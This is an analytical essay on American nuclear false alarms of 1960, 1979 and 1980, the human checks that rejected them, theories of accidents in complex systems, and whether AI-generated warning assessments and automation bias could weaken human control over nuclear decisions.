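Routine use can reveal what a model has left out, as it did when Thule's radar detected the Moon within a week of entering service. Borning agreed that routine operation exposes this kind of fault quickly. He was more worried about faults that might appear only when both countries had their forces on high alert. Engineers could fully test for those only by going through many such crises, which would be far too dangerous.

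**People use models too.** Smith did not think that human judgement escaped the problem, since people also work from simplified pictures of the world. Borning gives an example from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American military headquarters in Europe received four alarming reports:

| Report | What was really happening |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets were flying over Turkey | A flock of swans was flying over Turkey |
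| A hundred Soviet fighters were over Syria | An escort was accompanying the Syrian president |
| Someone had shot down a British bomber over Syria | The bomber had come down with mechanical trouble |
| A Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles | The fleet was on a scheduled exercise |

Each report had an innocent explanation, but together they looked like preparations for war. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that they might set off NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

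Smith concluded that a few seconds were too little time for a human or a computer to make a decision about nuclear weapons. He suggested that negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

### Did the computers or the missiles set the deadline?

Soviet missiles would have reached the United States just as quickly without computers, and Borning writes that the short warning times made computers necessary. Slower computers would have left officers less time, because the missiles would have kept flying while the data were processed. The computers' speed therefore gave people some of the minutes they used to reject the false alarms.

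The deadline also depended on what the two governments had chosen to build and how they planned to use it. Borning attributes the pressure to launch quickly to reliance on missiles and command posts in fixed places, and to new weapons accurate enough to destroy them. By his figures, half the warheads from older American Titan II missiles would land within about 1,300 metres of their target, compared with 280 metres for the newer Minuteman III. Soviet missiles had improved by a similar amount, which strengthened the case for launch on warning.

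The same warning computers would have put much less pressure on the President if policy had allowed more time to respond. Bruce Blair proposed that the United States wait 24 hours after a Soviet attack before authorising any offensive operation. Missiles on submarines could have survived that long, but Borning thought the harder question was whether the communications needed to order their use would survive too.

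Wiener warned about using a device that people cannot interfere with once they have started it. Ballistic missiles fit that description better than the warning computers did.

The computers did create one problem of speed. In November 1979, 427M sent the false warning to other headquarters before anyone at NORAD had assessed it. But those headquarters received only a warning on a screen, which officers could still reject.

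In these alarms, the officers could reject a warning without knowing what had caused it. In June 1980, according to the Department of Defense memorandum, the boards that displayed the computers' results also displayed any indications from the sensors. The officers saw none, and suspected from the beginning that the alarm was false. Wiener was right that people may not understand a machine's behaviour until long after it has finished, and nobody ever fully explained the November alarm. He thought this delay could make human criticism useless, but it did not do so in these alarms.

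NORAD's own staff were in a worse position in June 1980, because they could not see what their equipment was sending. Working faster would not have helped them without that feedback. An analogy of Wiener's describes their situation quite well. He had compared people who lack information about their machines to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies.

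### Did SAC act before anyone could check?

The engine starts are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that people had enough time. On 3 June 1980 SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft less than two minutes after the first false count, while NORAD's formal assessment took about 15 minutes. Borning writes that about 100 B-52 crews received the order, but he places it after the later false displays at SAC and the Pentagon, which would make the response much slower. However, the Department of Defense memorandum and NORAD's talking paper both support the two-minute figure.

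Nuclear forces began to react before the command posts had finished evaluating the warning, which is close to what Wiener feared. But a person gave the order, and he probably had good reason to doubt the warning, since SAC had already checked with NORAD by telephone.

According to the Department of Defense memorandum, SAC took these steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous, to make sure that its forces would survive. The duty controller did not need to believe the warning to go ahead, so more time to study the screen might not have changed his decision. He had to act quickly because the bombers would have had only a few minutes to escape an SLBM.

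The order was also easy to reverse, and SAC's commander soon had the crews shut down their engines. The alarm therefore meets only half of the test for speed, because SAC acted before the evaluation was complete but could still undo its action.

On 3 June the duty controller obeyed his standing instruction after NORAD had contradicted the warning. The officers who wrote the instruction wanted SAC to respond to doubtful warnings, so he did what they meant, and it would be unfair to call him as literal as a machine.

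The second engine start, on 6 June, is harder to defend, because SAC's instruction made no exception for a display with a known fault. SAC later changed the rule, which suggests that its commanders had not wanted engines started in such a case, and that the best example of literalism in June 1980 may be a person following the rule as written.

### What could the alarms not test?

The alarms cannot test Wiener's fear that a machine might find a destructive way to achieve the goal people had given it, because the warning computers only produced reports. They did not pursue a goal or choose a strategy, and they could not launch a missile. Thule's computers relied on an incomplete model of the world, the fault Smith described. Wiener's bottle factory could ruin its owner even with an accurate count of its bottles, because its goal was wrong.

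In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener used as an example, an enchanted broom keeps carrying water and will cause a flood unless someone stops it. Starting a war, by contrast, required people to act. If every officer had ignored the screens in November 1979, no American missile would have been launched. The officers' success in rejecting false reports is therefore weak evidence that they could have stopped a machine that was already carrying out an attack.

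Some proposals of the 1980s came closer to the machines that worried Wiener. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested a system that would launch about 50 Minuteman missiles when infrared satellites detected a massive attack. Planners would settle the procedure in advance, and national leaders would only have to judge that the attack was real. The missiles could take off unarmed and wait for a coded command to arm them, so a false alarm would not have to end in a nuclear explosion. Borning objected that the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles approaching and might retaliate. The plan also did not require confirmation from radar, so a fault affecting the satellites could have been enough to trigger a launch.

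The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile defence, would have left people even less time. To hit Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning, it would have had to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, leaving national leaders almost no chance to decide anything. Its director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, suggested reducing the risk of an accident by putting important parts of the system under automatic control only during a crisis. Borning replied that a crisis was the worst possible time for the system to activate by accident.

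## Did the human checks work as intended?

Officers correctly rejected the data during the false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980, and nobody ordered an attack. The checks worked less well at ending the response to an alarm. On 3 June 1980, bomber crews stayed on alert and an airborne command post took off after NORAD had called the warning false.

### Three standards for success

The least demanding standard for the human checks is that nobody ordered an attack. A stricter standard is that officers judged the data correctly, and the strictest is that the response stopped once they had.

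| Alarm | Did anyone order an attack? | Did officers judge the data correctly? | Did the response then stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | No | Yes, in an unknown time | Unknown |
| 9 November 1979 | No | Yes, within six to eight minutes | Probably, though aircraft had already taken off |
| 3 June 1980 | No | Yes, with NORAD's formal assessment after about 15 minutes | No; the bomber alert lasted another 18 minutes |
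| 6 June 1980 | No | Yes, in under four minutes | No; the bomber alert lasted another 13 minutes |

The absence of an attack order is weak evidence of how well the officers performed. No warning reached the President, so several steps would have remained before a launch even if officers at NORAD had misjudged the warnings.

SAC's commanders wanted bomber crews to reach their aircraft before anyone knew whether a warning was real, so the system worked as intended when crews started their engines on 3 June. The later part of that half hour is harder to defend.

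### Brown's case for the "human safeguards"

Harold Brown defended the system within two weeks of the November 1979 alarm. In the report that Odom forwarded, he told President Carter that people at every level had used good judgement and that the design let people override computer mistakes. In his covering memorandum, Brzezinski summarised Brown's conclusion as a vindication of the system.

The alarms of 1980 made Brown more worried about the computers, but not about the human safeguards. In the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June, he called the situation "very serious" but told Carter that the safeguards had "worked well". Six days later, he suggested telling the public that they would catch every false alert, whatever its cause.

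The strongest evidence for Brown's view is that the officers had something to check the false reports against. In November 1979 and June 1980 they could see that working satellites and radars had detected no attack. In June they could also compare the command posts' displays, which disagreed with one another. The officers of October 1960 had less information, but they noticed that the radar had predicted no points of impact.

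None of this shows that the safeguards would catch every false alert. Brown himself described a serious gap in them in *False Alerts* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum he sent to Carter in August. NORAD's staff were the people best qualified to analyse the false data, but they could not see the data, and this had delayed the resolution of the June alarms.

Brown also explained why the existing error checks had missed the false numbers. The computers removed simple checks from messages and restored them as the data passed between parts of the system, so a fault between those two steps could go undetected. By August the checks stayed with the data throughout, but Brown thought a burst of errors could still get past them. 427M contained 552 circuit boards broadly similar to the one that had failed, all of commercial rather than military quality.

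Outside computer experts gave Carter a more careful reassurance than Brown's. According to the memorandum, they concluded that the events of 3 and 6 June "by themselves could not have led to an improper use of nuclear weapons". The words "by themselves" leave open what might have happened if the same fault had coincided with something else.

### Sagan and the theory of normal accidents

That possibility is central to Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which uses the history of American nuclear weapons to test two theories about dangerous technologies. One is the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory.

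Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both "interactively complex", meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and "tightly coupled", meaning that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

The warning computers had both features that Perrow's theory associates with accidents, complex interactions and tight coupling. In November 1979, a test of whether 427M could handle an attack produced a false report of one, and investigators never found out how. 427M then sent the report to the other headquarters before anyone at NORAD could assess it. But warnings were much less tightly coupled to a launch, because several groups of people had to confer and decide first. Perrow's theory therefore explains the false alarms better than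 it predicts an accidental war.

Adding a safeguard also adds a part that can fail, and it makes the whole system harder to understand. For example, NORAD continuously sent a filler message to make sure that the lines would work in an attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip turned copies of it into false warnings. The simulated attack of November 1979 likewise began on a backup computer, which NORAD needed in case the main one failed.

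Direct lines from the sensors to SAC and the Pentagon also helped the officers by bypassing NORAD's computers. Without these lines, SAC and the Pentagon would have had to rely on NORAD's version of the data, and more displays of that data would have repeated the same error.

Sagan complained that defence officials blamed cheap chips or careless individuals. More broadly, according to the National Security Archive, he thought they were reluctant to learn from mistakes and had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

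Brown's August memorandum only partly supports this. He listed three causes of the June alarms: the failed circuit, inadequate error detection and NORAD's inability to monitor its own messages. He wrote that correcting any one of them beforehand would have prevented the alarms or ended them sooner. He also accepted the outside experts' view that nobody was likely to make such a large system completely failure-proof.

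In public, officials emphasized the chip much more. Brown had told Carter in June that they should be "brutally honest internally" but make the repairs with as little publicity as possible. Sagan's criticism fits what the Pentagon told the public better than what Brown told the President.

Sagan thought officials might have sent up bombers, or done worse, if a false alarm had come during a political crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. The simplest reason for rejecting the June alarms was that the sensors had detected no missiles. A Soviet test launch would have removed that reason.

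The chance of such a coincidence is easy to estimate roughly. Brown put the number of Soviet tests at 50 to 60 a year. Suppose that there were 55, spread evenly through the year, and that each missile flew for 30 minutes. For a test to overlap with the 32 minutes of the 3 June alarm, its launch would have to fall within a period of 62 minutes:

chance of an overlap ≈ 55 × 62 ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ 0.65 percent

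That is about 1 in 150, or about 1 in 250 for the eight minutes of November 1979. A coincidence was unlikely during any one alarm, but the total risk would grow if serious alarms kept happening.

Most tests would also have been easy to tell apart from the false data, since they involved only a few missiles flying in harmless directions. A launch like the ambiguous one from the Kuril Islands that Odom reported in March 1980 would have been more worrying. If the failed chip had been producing counts of 200 SLBMs at the same moment, the people checking the warning would have had to explain a real missile and a false attack together.

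### The reply from high-reliability theory

The rival theory in Sagan's book is more optimistic. It grew out of work by Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley, who studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* describes how they used ethnographic methods, observing people at their ordinary work instead of starting from accidents.

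High-reliability theorists do not assume that people are perfectly rational. In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), Sagan says they hold the "much more plausible belief" that a well-designed organisation can compensate for human frailties. Such organisations give safety a high priority, provide backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes.

Officers at NORAD and the other command posts held several routine missile display conferences a day, so by June 1980 they had a great deal of practice in comparing data. Afterwards the commands corrected the specific faults that the alarms had exposed. A high-reliability theorist could say that the organisation withstood a failure and became safer.

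NORAD launched ten fighters in November 1979 but none in June 1980, which the National Security Archive offers as another sign of learning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because NORAD's own screens showed no attack in June, so its staff had no reason to launch fighters whether or not they had learned anything.

NORAD was good at recovering from errors that had reached its screens, but much slower to remove their causes. It asked for a separate test computer and did not get one until simulated missiles had appeared on live screens. The fault that sent bomber crews to their aircraft on 3 June 1980 had caused brief false counts six days earlier, on 28 May.

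The two theories also overlap less than the argument between their supporters suggests. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Nancy Leveson and colleagues, argues that both sides have confused reliability with safety. The false alarms show why the difference matters. Thule's radar was reliable in October 1960, in that it worked as designed, but it still reported the Moon as a threat. The multiplexer was unreliable in June 1980, but its failure did not lead to a launch because officers had other information.

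More reliable parts would therefore have prevented only some of the alarms. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson advises against unnecessary complexity, even if the system can then do less. NORAD's later filler message, which had no places for missile counts, followed that principle.

### Could officers become too used to false alarms?

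Marshall Shulman complained of "complacency" after the November alarm, in the memorandum published by the National Security Archive, but he was not claiming that the safeguards had failed. His draft reply to Brezhnev said that the incident had demonstrated their reliability.

Shulman objected that a successful recovery could become an excuse for tolerating the next error. Events in the following months support his objection to some extent. The safeguards NORAD added after the November alarm covered test data but not a faulty multiplexer.

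Brown had the opposite worry. He told Carter on 7 June that he was determined to keep repeated false alarms from causing "a real alarm to be ignored". An officer who has seen hundreds of harmless warnings may reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too. In a real attack, that officer could spend most of the available time doubting the warning.

Neither man's worry is easy to test with the alarms, because every one of them was false. An officer who dismissed all warnings without looking at the evidence would have been right every time in 1960, 1979 and 1980. The best evidence that officers did assess the warnings comes from the real launches of March 1980. They treated the missile with the unusual track as a possible threat, brought in senior commanders and stood down once they knew where it was going.

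Measures that reduce false alarms can also delay the response to a real attack. Under SAC's new rule, the duty officer usually compared two sources before alerting the crews. This reduced unnecessary engine starts, but it might have kept the crews in their barracks longer if the sensors or their lines had failed at the start of a real attack.

### Why did the response continue after officers stopped believing the warning?

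Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the June alarms from the declassified records in a 2023 post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project. He concluded that having a person involved "does not really guarantee anything". Officers could see that the sensors had detected no attack, but still gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers because they had procedures to follow when numbers appeared.

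Podvig counts at least three negative answers from NORAD on 3 June before its formal "no". SAC's staff heard one by telephone, NORAD then declared all clear, and during the missile display conference NORAD assessed the information as false. The NMCC still convened a threat assessment conference nine minutes later. Hart and Goldwater explained this as a way of ending the incident and informing everyone, an explanation Podvig calls "way too generous". He asks why the officers did not end the incident earlier if they wanted to, and why ending it required a higher conference.

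His criticism of the threat assessment conference is persuasive, because that conference set off the launch of the Pacific airborne command post. But he goes too far when he argues that even the missile display conferences should not have taken place. Their purpose was to compare displays, and the NMCC's own screen had begun to show 200 SLBMs only two minutes before its duty officer called the first conference. The duty officer may not have known what NORAD had told SAC.

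On 6 June the missile display conference ended after two minutes, but SAC kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes more. Podvig finds this hard to justify. *3/6 June False Indications* records stray missile counts for ten minutes after the conference ended. SAC stood down three minutes after they stopped, so its officers may have wanted the screens clear before they sent the crews away. If so, they were being cautious, but they were also letting counts that everyone had rejected determine how long the crews sat in their aircraft.

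The checklists had no option for an officer who did not trust the equipment and could not explain its behaviour. Podvig suggests that they needed one, and the officers apparently did not feel free to invent it. He blames the assumption, built into the procedures, that a Soviet attack might come at any minute. Even the senators were concerned that an enemy might put false data into the system to cause confusion before an attack. An officer trained to consider that possibility could have treated an obvious malfunction as a reason to stay on alert.

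In *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, Sheena Phillips, a researcher at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had already pointed out that the Pacific aircraft took off late. She argued that nobody could guarantee that future alerts would end as quickly, especially in a crisis. She wrongly listed a threat assessment conference for 6 June, but her argument does not depend on it.

### Would an AI assessment be harder to dismiss?

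Podvig wrote about the June alarms because he was interested in how artificial intelligence might affect nuclear decisions. He asks readers to imagine that SAC's officers had seen an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of a row of numbers. They could have telephoned NORAD, but the call might not have helped if nobody there understood how the system had produced the assessment.

An AI assessment could also have removed two signs that the June alarms were false: the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different posts saw different numbers. A system that combined all the data would probably produce a more coherent account, and it could send the same account to every post.

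Wright describes the simulated attack of November 1979 as showing the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack. Officers formally rejected it in six to eight minutes, but took about 15 to reject the nonsensical data of 3 June 1980. The more convincing picture was therefore not harder to dismiss, probably because NORAD's staff could see both the false attack and the sensor data that contradicted it in November, whereas in June they could not see the false counts.

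This suggests that an AI assessment would be most dangerous if it replaced the officers' view of the original data. If they could still check the satellites and radars separately, a mistaken assessment might be no harder to reject than the simulation. They would lose that independent check if the same AI system also interpreted the sensor readings.

People may also fail to use a check they have. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine's advice automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events the aid did not point out. Some also followed its incorrect advice when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

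An officer with a false missile count on one display and clean sensor readings on another was in a similar position, but the officers of 1979 and 1980 mostly believed the sensors. This may be because they dealt with odd readings every day and knew that the equipment made mistakes. An AI system that was almost always right would give its users much less practice in doubting it.

Knowledge of the technology seems to matter too. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to defer to it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. No participant in either experiment faced a possible nuclear attack, so the results show a general tendency and cannot predict what a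 trained warning officer would do.

The psychologist James Reason described a related problem with layered safety systems. The layers protect against single failures, but they make the system harder for its operators to understand and leave them little to do except watch it. A check by such an operator may be less effective than it appears on an organisation chart.

New equipment is especially likely to cause surprises. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, when satellite infrared sensors were new, observers mistook a fire at a broken gas pipeline for a laser attack on one. Thule's radar reported the Moon within a week of entering service. An AI warning system would presumably also go through a period when nobody knew all the harmless things that could cause it to give a false alarm.

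Podvig points out that people already make nuclear decisions with information that computers have processed, and he thinks the danger from AI may differ only in degree. In his view, the design of the command system and the assumptions behind it matter more than the particular technology.

### What does a promise of human control cover?

American officials have repeatedly said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. Podvig quotes Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, as saying that AI should not be "in the loop" or deciding how and when to use a nuclear weapon. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

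The agreement between Biden and Xi rules out a machine that launches missiles on its own. The warning system of 1979 and 1980 already met that condition, because the computers could only report an incoming attack and only the President could authorise a US one. The agreement would not have prevented any of the false alarms or shortened the response to them.

The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 went further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the President's decision and to carrying it out. The false alarms arose at the first of these stages. But there were people at that stage in June 1980 too, and NORAD's staff could not correct data they could not see. The promise would mean more if it also covered what information those people must have and how much time they should get to consider it.

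The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which may have been operational into the early 1990s, shows how limited a human check can be. According to the National Security Archive, under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few people in an underground bunker could fire command rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles. These people would have had little means of checking what had happened. Bruce Blair was uneasy about giving so few people this power in a system with so much automation.

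### How much can a few alarms prove?

The table at the beginning of this section lists four alarms, and officers judged all four correctly. Suppose that they had a chance *p* of mistaking a serious false alarm for an attack, and that each alarm was independent of the others. The chance of four correct judgements in a row would be:

(1 − *p*)⁴

If officers had a 10 percent chance of misjudging each alarm, they would still get all four right about 66 percent of the time. The chance of getting all four right falls below 5 percent only if the chance of misjudging each alarm is above about 53 percent. The four alarms can therefore rule out very poor judgement, but they cannot show that the officers' judgement was good enough for nuclear weapons. The evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because the two June alarms had the same cause and involved many of the same procedures.

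A larger sample is more reassuring. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 missile display conferences on possible threats to North America and never concluded that an attack was under way. The same calculation rules out an error rate above about 2 percent. But at the 1979 rate of 78 conferences a year, a 2 percent error rate would still mean more than one serious misjudgement a year. Most of the 147 were also probably easy cases, such as missiles flying in harmless directions, so they are weaker evidence of how officers would handle a hard one.

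*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) covers Soviet cases, which could add to the evidence. In the best-known case, Stanislav Petrov rejected a satellite warning in September 1983, apparently because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Podvig cautions that the full story is more complicated. Petrov's reasoning would not have helped in November 1979, when American screens showed an attack of a believable size. The Soviet officers had different equipment and rules, so their successes cannot simply be added to the American total.

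The biggest gap in the evidence is that few false alarms came during crises. The false report of an attack on Tampa in October 1962 came on the last day of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States did not retaliate. That is encouraging, but it is one case, from before the United States had warning satellites, 427M or a launch-under-attack option. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 came when relations with Moscow were poor but neither government had reason to expect an attack that day, so officers could treat a clean sensor reading as reassuring. During a crisis, when NORAD was prepared to regard an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, the same officers using the same checklists might have interpreted a silent sensor differently.
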